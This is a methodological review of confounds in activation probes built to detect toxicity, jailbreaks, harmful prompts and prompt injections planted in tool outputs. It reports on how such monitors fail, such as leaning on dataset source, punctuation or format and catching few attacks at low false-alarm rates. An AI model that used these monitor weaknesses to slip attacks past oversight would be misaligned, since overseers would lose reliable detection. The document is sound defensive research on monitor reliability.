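In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found that a probe detected toxicity better than a strong lexical baseline. The baseline was a TF-IDF classifier trained on about 5,000 labelled texts from ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It reached an AUROC of 0.90, while the probe, on Qwen2.5 7B, reached 0.976.

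Lee and Kondor then transferred their probes to other models without using labels from them. They gave both models the same unlabelled texts and fitted a linear map between the parts of the activations the probes used. The toxicity probe scored about 0.95 on Qwen2.5 3B and 0.93 on Mistral 7B. This tests transfer to a new model rather than a new dataset, so it doesn't address the kind of failure Wang and colleagues found.

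Two altered test sets come closer to answering that question. One excludes every text containing any of the TF-IDF classifier's 50 most predictive words. The other has balanced classes with matched vocabulary.

| Concept | Test set | TF-IDF (AUROC) | Probe transferred to Qwen2.5 3B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Standard | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| Toxicity | Predictive words removed | 0.751 | 0.969 |
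| Toxicity | Vocabulary matched | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | Standard | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| Jailbreaking | Vocabulary matched | 0.828 | 0.778 |

The first test is partly biased against TF-IDF, because the words most useful to TF-IDF determined which texts to remove. The hard subset of SNLI had the same bias against the classifier used to select it. Even so, the toxicity probe did not get worse without those words, so it can't have depended on them heavily. Its drop of 0.10 on the matched set suggests that it relied partly on vocabulary, unless the matched texts are also harder for other reasons.

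Jailbreaking, the attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, gave the opposite result. Removing texts with the 50 most predictive words removed every jailbreak from the test set, which left none to detect. TF-IDF also beat the transferred probe on the matched set. A cut-off of 0.9 would have flagged both the toxicity and jailbreaking baselines, but only the toxicity probe clearly detected anything beyond the words.

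The n-gram baseline is also less likely to reveal a confound when it has few training examples. The TF-IDF toxicity classifier scored 0.668 on the standard test with 25 labels and 0.836 with 500. Training the baseline on more examples from the same source, where they exist, would make it more sensitive to confounds.

### XSTest: a weaker baseline and imperfect transfer

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose unsafe prompts reuse the alarming words of its safe ones. Each test held out a whole type of prompt together with its contrasting type. The best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier using single words scored 0.679, and one using length alone scored 0.508. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. XSTest passed the lexical check fairly well for a harmful-prompt dataset.

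The probes still did worse on OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe. Their AUROCs fell by between 0.09 and 0.24, while the text classifier's fell by 0.09, to 0.640. Removing the most obvious lexical cues was not enough to make the probes transfer well. Some of the drop may come from OR-Bench itself, because its safe prompts are deliberately difficult and moderation labels can be wrong.

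The measured false alarm rate depended heavily on the choice of harmless test prompts. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the alarming but safe prompts, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. An evaluation with only Alpaca as the harmless class would not have revealed this weakness.

### Removing cues before training

Before fitting any probe for *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) checked the data and found that final punctuation was a confound. In the versions used, every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts. This difference alone separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from all prompts.

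A probe that relied entirely on the full stop would have ranked HarmBench prompts no better than chance against Alpaca, because none of the HarmBench prompts ended in punctuation. After the fix, probes trained on 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca ranked HarmBench above Alpaca with an average AUROC of 0.961 across 12 small models. The average was 0.962 for JailbreakBench, another set of harmful prompts that was also not used in training.

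The check found the confound in advance, but Llorente-Saguer did not train a probe on the original punctuation for comparison, so it is unclear how much the fix helped. The paper compares the probes with perplexity (how predictable a prompt is to the model) and with directions fitted without harmful examples, but not with word counts, so vocabulary shared by the harmful collections could explain some of the transfer.

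These results show that a probe trained on one harmful and one harmless collection can rank prompts from new sources well. Wang and colleagues used different training collections, a different layer and a different way of reducing each prompt to one vector, so the punctuation fix is only one possible reason the results differ. But good ranking is not enough for a monitor. Llorente-Saguer's probes had an average AUROC of 0.982 on the full evaluation set but caught only 80% of harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%. ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.939 and caught only 30%.

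Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, balanced a cue instead of deleting it. Their probes are meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in the tool outputs an AI agent reads. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an attack. Adding such texts to the training data cut the rate to between 3% and 16% in applications included in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks detected depended on the model and on how they set the threshold. The same additions also helped a text-only filter, so a fall in false alarms does not by itself show that a probe detects more than wording.

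## Prompt-attack probes and the identity of the source dataset

When each class comes from a single collection, a probe can separate the classes by their authors' habits. Pooling many collections can reduce this problem, but less so if most of them contain only one class. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied such a pool of 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads).

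### Guessing the label from the source

This check needs only each dataset's size and its share of malicious prompts. It labels every prompt with the more common class in that prompt's dataset, then counts how many labels are correct. The table uses Fomin's published figures, which merge two similar datasets.

| Source | Prompts | Guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets, all malicious | 23,120 | Malicious | 23,120 |
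| Five datasets, all harmless | 40,921 | Harmless | 40,921 |
| BIPIA (95.3% malicious) | 15,000 | Malicious | 14,295 |
| WildJailbreak (90.5%) | 2,210 | Malicious | 2,000 |
| Jayavibhav (49.7%) | 10,000 | Harmless | 5,030 |
| Qualifire (40.0%) | 5,000 | Harmless | 3,000 |
| Deepset (37.2%) | 546 | Harmless | 343 |
| SafeGuard (30.3%) | 8,236 | Harmless | 5,740 |
| Total | 105,033 | | 94,449 |

The guesses are right for 94,449 of the 105,033 prompts (89.9%), compared with 53.3% for always answering "harmless". Scoring each prompt by the malicious share of its dataset gives an AUROC of about 0.974.

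Fomin's linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.996, only 0.022 above the source baseline. Still, the probe must have learned more than which dataset each prompt came from. It misranked 0.4% of malicious-harmless pairs, compared with 2.6% for the source baseline. It also correctly classified 94.5% of new prompts from Jayavibhav, where knowing the source barely helps predict the label.

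A probe can exploit a prompt's source dataset only if the activations encode it. Fomin trained linear classifiers to identify the source dataset, and they were right 89.1% of the time using last-layer activations, compared with 14.3% for always guessing the largest dataset. Accuracy rose to 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, each meant to represent a single concept.

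A probe can unsurprisingly identify the source dataset when the sources are as different as office emails and attempts to extract a password, but similar sources are also distinguishable. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear probe was 72.5% accurate at identifying which of three collections of chatbot conversations a user's text came from, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers had already removed obvious markers and hidden the chatbot's replies. An auditor should therefore expect to recover the source in almost any pool. Checking how the source relates to the label is more informative, because the source would not help to predict the label if every dataset had the same share of malicious prompts.

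### Holding out whole datasets

Ordinary cross-validation puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUROC of Fomin's Llama probe fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996, and leave-one-dataset-out evaluation lowered it by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

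The source-majority calculation is retrospective evidence for this gap. It correctly indicated that the cross-validated score could be too high, but no one could have used it to predict that the smallest model's score would drop twice as much as the largest model's, because the data was the same for all four models.

Some of the drop may come from pooling scores across datasets rather than from worse ranking within them. Most of the datasets have only one class and therefore no AUROC of their own, so Fomin pooled the held-out scores. These came from a different probe for each dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, pooling can lower AUROC even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) saw this in a later pool of 29 datasets. For one type of probe, AUROC averaged 0.844 within held-out datasets but was 0.747 when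 they pooled the scores.

In that larger pool, 22 datasets had only one class, and guessing each dataset's majority class would correctly label about 93.5% of the prompts. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.998 in cross-validation and 0.796 over the seven held-out datasets with both classes. These seven may be harder than the rest of the pool, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

A third study shows that a worse result on the source check need not mean a larger failure. In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026), each source supplied only attacks or only harmless text, so guessing by source would be right every time. Narendra held out sources in pairs, one attack and one harmless, and probed four models built to screen prompts. Average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 for attacks in the user's own message and 0.96 to 0.98 for attacks hidden in other material, both higher than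 the 0.796 from the pool of 29. The source check would therefore have ranked the three pools in the wrong order, though this comparison is rough because the models and test data differed and averaging AUROC over pairs avoids the pooling problem.

### Where the failures fell

Six of Fomin's datasets came with official test sets. For each of these datasets, the table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on new prompts when the dataset was included in training with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out.

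| Dataset | Source-majority guess (%) | Dataset in training (%) | Dataset held out (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50.3 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100.0 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 60.0 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 100.0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 62.8 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 69.7 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

Jayavibhav had the largest gap. If a dataset's own class balance determined the size of its gap, Jayavibhav would have had the smallest, and Mosscap and Enron the largest. Single-class datasets could also transfer well. For example, the probe correctly classified 99.6% of the harmless prompts in Dolly without having trained on any of them.

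The two accuracy columns come from different prompts, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so small gaps between the columns mean little. The default cut-off contributes to the larger gaps. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, and a user would not know it in advance. But AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, also varied widely, from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard.

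Jayavibhav's gap may exist because the probe learned a cue that separates the classes only within that dataset, such as a template used for its attacks. A check that treats the whole dataset as one source cannot find such a cue, but word-level tests within the dataset might. Jayavibhav's labels may also follow a different definition of malicious from the other datasets' labels, in which case even a probe without shortcuts would lose accuracy.

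Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points on five mixed-class datasets, excluding the heavily imbalanced BIPIA, and concluded that single-class datasets do not drive the gap. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the probe tested on Jayavibhav had trained on eleven single-class datasets and could have labelled each Jayavibhav prompt according to which of those datasets it resembled.

Accuracy on a held-out dataset probably depends on which similar datasets remain in training and how they are labelled. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, accuracy on them averaged 71.1%, but it fell to 44.6% when both were missing from training. Removing similar datasets sometimes helped. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, rose by 9.9 points when the two other datasets of hidden injections were also removed.

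The problem is severe for harmless prompts that involve tools. David and colleagues' linear probe flagged every attack in the held-out InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs. But it also flagged 93% of the prompts in xLAM and 99.6% of those in APIGen-MT, two harmless tool-use datasets, when each was held out. Another type of probe flagged only 0.1% of xLAM but missed 93% of InjecAgent. Fomin's pool had no harmless tool-use dataset, so it's unclear whether the Llama probe, which flagged 98.9% of InjecAgent, detected the injections or just an unfamiliar format. A probe on the smallest model, trained on the same datasets, detected none of these attacks. Counting labels by format as well as by source would have revealed the lack of harmless tool-use data before training.

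When the test data comes from the same sources as the training data, a source check can predict where a classifier's errors will fall. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, trained a neural network on data from many studies to distinguish scans of mutant mouse skulls from scans of normal ones. The network was 87.2% accurate, and a classifier given only the name of the study was 87.4% accurate. The network labeled 68% of normal mice as mutants when their study had also supplied mutants, but only 4% when their study had supplied only normal mice, as expected from a rule based on source. The equivalent check in Fomin's pool would be cross-validated accuracy on the roughly 700 harmless prompts in BIPIA, which such a rule would label malicious. When a whole dataset is held out, the probe has learned no rule for that source, and its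 errors depend on which training data the held-out dataset resembles.

### Overlap between datasets

A held-out dataset is an easier test if some of its prompts also occur elsewhere in the pool. Fomin compared the datasets using text embeddings and activations and found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All were harmless prompts shared between harmless datasets. Removing them would probably widen the gap.

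Narendra screened sources for overlap before training. A source qualified only if at most 5% of its prompts shared a 13-word sequence with other sources of the same class and at most 5% had a close paraphrase in those sources, as measured by sentence embeddings. AdvBench failed because about 15% of its prompts had close paraphrases, and HarmBench failed because about 10% did. OpenOrca, SafeGuard and the harmless part of Deepset failed on shared word sequences.

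The screening results match the size of the gap for four of the six datasets in the table above. SafeGuard and Deepset failed the screening and had the smallest gaps, while Mosscap and Enron passed and lost 17 to 20 points. Overlap may therefore explain why probes seemed to generalize so easily to SafeGuard. But Narendra compared the sources with a different pool, and other datasets don't fit the pattern. Dolly passed but transferred almost perfectly, and HarmBench failed but the Llama probe detected only 42.8% of its prompts.

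Overlap between training and test prompts from the same dataset inflates the score on a random split. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for a text classifier on a random split where 70.1% of test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set made up mostly of three attack types withheld from training. Comparing the openings of training and test prompts is a quick way to find shared templates before fitting a probe.

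### Whether source information causes the failures

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the probe's weights with and without each dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of sparse-autoencoder feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's coefficient retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.15. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights met this definition. The number depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 7 at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

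Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Mosscap supplied nearly all the password-extraction attempts, so a feature that correctly detected them could still lose most of its weight when Mosscap is removed. Weight can also move between features that carry similar information. Retention is useful for choosing which features to inspect, but it requires fitting a probe for every dataset, so it can't replace a check on the data.

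Deleting the 14 features barely changed the average AUROC over held-out mixed-class datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, although Deepset gained 2.8 points and Jayavibhav lost 2.4. Fomin concludes that other features compensated and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Because the autoencoder has 131,072 features, the experiment shows only that these 14 were dispensable, not that the probe did not rely on the source dataset.

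Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets, then retrained the probes. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average. If source information had only reduced the probes' accuracy, removing it should have raised accuracy. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

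These results don't rule out source information as a cause of the gap, because the removed directions probably included part of the target concept. Distinguishing AdvBench from Dolly partly means distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so a source classifier is likely to use harm as a cue. A better test would remove only the directions that distinguish harmless datasets from one another or malicious datasets from one another. Fomin's other attempts to close the gap included reweighting the datasets and training a network to hide the source, but none raised overall accuracy on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 points.

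Changing the training examples gives clearer evidence of cause. Kale and Vishwanath added harmless look-alikes to the training data of their injection probes and also tested a confound involving position. In the standard data, attacks and harmless examples come from different points in an agent's conversation. Seven numbers describing position and text length distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the model. Kale and Vishwanath then added examples from attack-free conversations, taken at the points where attacks usually appear. With the same type of classifier at the same layer, false alarms at those points fell from 57% to 22%. Adding as many harmless examples from other points lowered them only to 45%, so the mismatch in position had caused many of the false alarms.

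Holding out whole applications would not have exposed this confound. The seven numbers still gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications missing from training, because one benchmark had generated the data for all of them in the same way. For a pool like Fomin's, the corresponding experiment would be to add harmless emails in LLMail's format and harmless tool outputs in InjecAgent's format, retrain the same probe, and check whether it makes fewer errors on other datasets.

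## Reasoning-type probes and predicting the label from metadata

In Fomin's pool, guessing from the source dataset gave the right label for about 90% of prompts. Sahoo and colleagues used a dataset in which the same guess is always right. They asked whether Qwen3-14B has separate internal representations for deduction (applying rules to reach a conclusion that must follow), induction (generalizing from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation for observations). They took 250 tasks from a benchmark for each type: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for induction, and, for abduction, αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains two observations. Each task's label was the benchmark it came from.

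A linear probe on the last prompt token reached 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32. Accuracy was near chance in the earliest layers, but this doesn't mean the prompts were hard to tell apart, because they all ended with the same words. Shuffling the labels 5,000 times never produced a score as high, which rules out luck but not a confound.

A second probe, trained to predict the benchmark, also scored 100%, but this adds nothing because it is the same probe with the classes renamed. Imperfections in the labels offer a better clue. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC questions may involve a mix of reasoning types. A probe that detected reasoning type should disagree with the label on ARC questions that call for deduction, so perfect agreement suggests that the probe detected the benchmark.

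### Measuring how much metadata reveals

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty about a label $Y$ is its entropy, $H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, and the mutual information between the label and a nuisance variable $A$ is

$$I(Y;A)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),$$

where $H(Y\mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known. With three equally common labels, $H(Y)=\log_2 3=1.585$ bits. The source leaves no uncertainty, so it provides all 1.585 bits.

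The number of answer options provides less information about the label. A third of the tasks have two options and must come from αNLI, which leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. The other two thirds have four options and are equally likely to come from LogiQA or ARC, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is $\tfrac13\cdot0+\tfrac23\cdot1=0.667$ bits, so the mutual information is $1.585-0.667=0.918$ bits. The best rule labels every two-option task "abductive" and every four-option task "deductive" (or every one "inductive"), and gets $250+250=500$ of the 750 tasks right.

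| Metadata | Information about the label (bits) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3% |
| Number of options | 0.918 | 66.7% |
| Source | 1.585 | 100% |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude correctly that the number of options is easy to exploit, but the result they cite doesn't support this. They report 33.3% for a logistic regression given only the number of options. Guessing would give the same figure, and logistic regression can easily learn the rule that scores 66.7%. They note that 33.3% is also αNLI's share of the tasks, so they may have reported the share that the option count identifies with certainty.

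They also compared LogiQA with ARC alone, where every task has four options. The probe was still nearly perfect. Holding only the number of options constant did little because the two benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject matter and the use of a background passage.

### A test with only one possible result

Sahoo and colleagues' main evidence comes from residualizing the activations. They used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the activations from three nuisance variables, source, option count and response length, and kept only the prediction errors, or residuals. Probes trained on the residuals scored about 33.5%, so they concluded that the separation had come entirely from format.

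The score would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented reasoning type perfectly. Subtracting what the source predicts gives every source the same average activation, apart from the small effect of the penalty, and each source is also a class, so all three classes end up with the same average. *LEACE* (2023) proved that when class averages are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores its input, for any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimizes. Replacing each example's score with the average score for its class never increases such a loss, and when the classes have the same average activation, a linear predictor's average score is the same for every class, so the result is a constant.

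The same argument applies to the training examples. If the classes in the training set have exactly the same average on every input, logistic regression does best by giving every example the same prediction, although a probe with 5,120 inputs and about 600 training examples could normally fit even random labels.

Making the class averages equal doesn't remove all information about the class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the class, and that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores 4 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise. Both average 0, but the second class ranks lower in 80% of cross-class pairs.

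Response length was also a questionable variable to remove because the model writes its response after computing the activation at the last prompt token. If deductive reasoning leads to longer answers, removing length also removes part of what the probe is meant to detect.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may have removed genuine signal, and they suggest removing only option count and response length. That test would also be inconclusive, because a probe that still worked could be using vocabulary or subject matter.

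A dataset in which source and reasoning type vary separately could settle this. Suppose one unit in the model has an activation of 10 on deductive tasks and 0 on others, and a second unit has an activation of 10 on LogiQA tasks and 0 on others. Their activations are identical in the original dataset. Now suppose each benchmark has 150 tasks of its usual type and 50 of each other type. The table shows how much higher each unit's average activation is on deductive tasks than on other tasks, before and after subtracting each source's average.

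| Unit responds to (invented) | Source and type identical | Source and type partly separate |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive tasks | 10 → 0 | 10 → 8.4 |
| LogiQA tasks | 10 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

The second dataset is the only one in which subtraction distinguishes a unit that responds to deduction from one that responds to the source. Sahoo and colleagues recommend building benchmarks that present all three types of reasoning in the same format, or probing for subtypes of reasoning within one benchmark.

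Their other two experiments don't fill the gap. In the first, they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the label 42.5% of the time. That is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, yet they read it as evidence of a largely uniform strategy. In the second, they tried to change the model's reasoning by adding the difference between two classes' average activations. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but with at most 15 tasks the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

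The metadata check, which needs only the list of benchmarks, shows that source and label coincide. No probe score on this dataset can therefore be evidence that the model represents types of reasoning, though the model may still have such representations. This case also cannot show whether the check predicts that a probe will fail on data from other sources, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run that test.

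### When removing a confound adds information

Residualizing can have the opposite effect with a nonlinear classifier. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case in which they treated the label itself as the confound and removed it, which is equivalent to removing source from Sahoo and colleagues' data. The AUROC of a decision tree that predicted whether bank customers would take up an offer rose from 0.75 to 0.98. Across ten benchmark datasets, linear models got worse, as expected, but nonlinear models often became nearly perfect.

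The subtraction itself adds the information, because residualizing a test example requires knowing its confound, which in this case is the class to be predicted. Suppose a yes-or-no feature, coded 1 or 0, averages 0.52 in the first class and 0.48 in the second. After subtracting these averages, it becomes −0.52 or 0.48 in the first class, and −0.48 or 0.52 in the second. The feature was almost useless before, but now its exact value reveals the class. A decision tree can separate the classes by placing cut-offs between the four values, but a single linear cut-off can't.

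Hamdan and colleagues checked whether confound removal had added information by first shuffling each feature, so that it could no longer predict anything. With shuffled features from the bank data, AUROC was 0.48 without removal and 0.99 with it. The problem also occurs with weaker confounds. Hamdan and colleagues used speech recordings from 126 people to predict who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Removing age, sex, education and depression score raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score gave 0.84 even with shuffled features. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a smaller rise after removing sex, age and education, and attributes it to the same problem.

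Researchers should therefore run the shuffled-feature check when a probe improves after they remove a confound, although Hamdan and colleagues found a simulated case that this check missed. They should also fit the regression separately within each training fold, because fitting it to the whole dataset makes the residuals in each class sum to zero. If a class's training examples then average slightly above zero, its test examples must average below zero, which can push a probe below chance.

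### Medical classifiers and their metadata

Medical researchers encountered these problems before language-model probes were common. Some measured how well metadata predicted the label and how well the trained classifier performed once the metadata was no longer informative.

An early warning that metadata can predict the label came from a 2011 contest to diagnose ADHD from brain scans. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) describes an entry that used only the scanning site, age, sex, handedness and IQ. It had the highest accuracy of the 21 teams, 62.5%. Some sites helped predict the diagnosis because every training participant from Pittsburgh and Washington University with good scans was healthy.

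Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking images by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

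The source check correctly indicated that 0.931 was inflated. The network scored only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual hospital systems, so telling the two systems apart accounted for much of its apparent skill. But pooling the data did not clearly make the network worse elsewhere. Networks trained on only one system scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. The Indiana data included just 39 pneumonia cases, so the comparison is imprecise. Zech and colleagues added the source-only calculation after outside review, so the evidence is retrospective.

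They also tested the cause directly by drawing training sets of equal size with different rates of pneumonia at the two systems. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training systems. When the rates differed about tenfold, its score rose on the training systems but not in Indiana.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), the metadata predicted fractures better than the images did. Hospital-process variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a classifier given the X-ray. Badgeley and colleagues then selected test images so that patients with and without fractures had similar metadata:

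| Variables matched in the test set | AUROC of the image classifier |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

Balancing only age and sex would have made the classifier look sound. A second fracture classifier, built by another group on other data, scored 0.99 both before and after matching. There were fewer variables to match on, so the unchanged score is weaker evidence that this classifier was free of shortcuts.

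The best evidence on ranking confounds comes from *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which planted artifacts such as compression and noise in images of skin lesions. Pavlak and colleagues varied how strongly each artifact was associated with cancer, trained classifiers, and tested them on images where the association was reversed. Artifacts with more mutual information with the label caused larger drops in AUROC. Among artifacts with equal mutual information, the ones a network could detect more easily caused larger drops, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The two measures therefore predicted which datasets would produce the worst failures, at least for planted artifacts and a worst-case test.

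An artifact can seem detectable only because it correlates with the class. When Pavlak and colleagues assigned an imaginary artifact mostly to cancer images, without changing any image, a network still predicted it well above chance by recognizing cancer. They therefore measured detectability among images with the same diagnosis. An auditor can likewise test whether activations reveal a nuisance variable within each class. This test is impossible in Sahoo and colleagues' dataset because each class has only one source.

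### Building a nuisance-only classifier

The medical cases suggest recording far more than the obvious variables. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, found that image height, image width and year were the most worrying attributes in a large collection of skin images, even though they had resized all the images. In a dataset of intensive-care records, the mere fact that a temperature was missing was easy to detect. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that classifiers trained on one dataset lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Classifiers trained on X-rays from a single region also performed poorly elsewhere, and the study recommends routine reporting of such metadata. For a probing dataset, useful variables include:

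- the source, the author or generating model, the prompt template, the annotator and the date
- the length of each part of the example, the number of options, the language, the punctuation and the formatting
- the example's position in a conversation or file
- which fields are empty

Variables derived from the label don't belong in the classifier. Badgeley and colleagues also excluded anything that was unknown when the X-ray was taken, and the same rule would exclude response length for a probe that reads the prompt.

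Testing one variable at a time can miss combinations. Suppose half of a dataset comes from a source whose harmful prompts are long and whose harmless ones are short, and the other half from a source with the opposite pattern. Source and length each have zero mutual information with the label, but together they determine it. A logistic regression on the two variables would score 50%, while a tree that splits on source and then on length would score 100%. Random forests and boosted trees combine many such trees, so they are a good default. A logistic regression is worth running too, since it takes little compute and may do better on a small dataset.

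Cross-validation for the metadata classifier should keep related examples in the same fold, as it should for the probe, but it should not hold out whole sources. If a source is missing from training, the classifier can't learn how that source relates to the label, so the confound would seem to disappear.

Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, recommend running the same analysis on control variables as on the real data. In their brain-imaging example, each of four runs contains one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two, so a standard t-test finds no relation between condition and trial order. But when a classifier is trained on three runs and tested on the fourth, two of the three training runs have the opposite order to the test run. A classifier that relies on trial order therefore gets every test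 trial wrong. Cross-validating on trial number alone reveals the problem, because accuracy is 0%. Leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, brings accuracy back to 50%.

Görgen and colleagues also recommend running the analysis on random data. In another experiment, each of their data points was an average over 12 left or 3 right button presses. Averages over fewer trials vary more, and a linear classifier can exploit a difference in variance even when the means are equal. They found a significant effect in 33% of random datasets instead of the expected 5%. Using equal numbers of trials reduced this to 5.4%. Averaging activations over all the tokens in a text could cause a similar problem if one class has longer texts. An auditor can test for this by replacing the activations with random numbers, averaging them over the same numbers of tokens, and training the same probe.

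*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* gives a practical layout for these comparisons. It predicts alcohol misuse, sex, and recruitment site from brain scans, and also predicts alcohol misuse from sex and from site. It repeats all five analyses after each attempt to correct for the confounds. The equivalent for a probe is to predict the label and each nuisance variable from the activations, and also predict the label from each nuisance variable.

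### Small samples and thresholds

Estimates of mutual information are too high in small samples. An extreme case is a unique identifier for each example. In Sahoo and colleagues' dataset, the usual formula would give it the full 1.585 bits, although it says nothing about a new example. For unrelated variables with $a$ and $c$ categories in a sample of $N$, the average estimate is about

$$\frac{(a-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

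In a dataset of 100 examples with two labels and 20 templates unrelated to the label, upward bias alone would make the estimated mutual information about 0.14 bits. Sorting a continuous variable such as length into fewer bins reduces the bias. Drenkow and colleagues merged categories with fewer than 100 members, but most probing datasets are too small for that. Held-out accuracy avoids this bias because an unrelated variable doesn't help predict the labels of new examples.

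A permutation test shows whether the result could be due to chance:

1. Compute the nuisance-only classifier's cross-validated score, or the mutual information.
2. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any tuning.
3. Do this $B$ times and count the $k$ shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.
4. Calculate $p=(k+1)/(B+1)$.

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.001. The shuffling must preserve the dataset's structure. For minimal pairs, this means randomly swapping the two labels within each pair. The average score over the shuffles also estimates the bias, which one can subtract from the mutual information.

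A non-significant result may only mean the dataset is small. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, make this point about probes for social bias, where a weak score can come from either an unbiased model or too little data. If a classifier's scores are unrelated to the label, its AUROC on $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative test examples has variance $(n_++n_-+1)/(12n_+n_-)$. Based on this formula, the table lists the AUROC needed for significance in a one-sided 5% test and the approximate true AUROC that the test would detect 80% of the time.

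| Test examples per class | Significant above | Detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

These figures apply to a single held-out test set. Cross-validated scores need the permutation test because the folds share training data. When there are many nuisance variables, Görgen and colleagues suggest correcting for multiple testing only among the less important ones, so that the test stays sensitive to confounds researchers have good reason to suspect.

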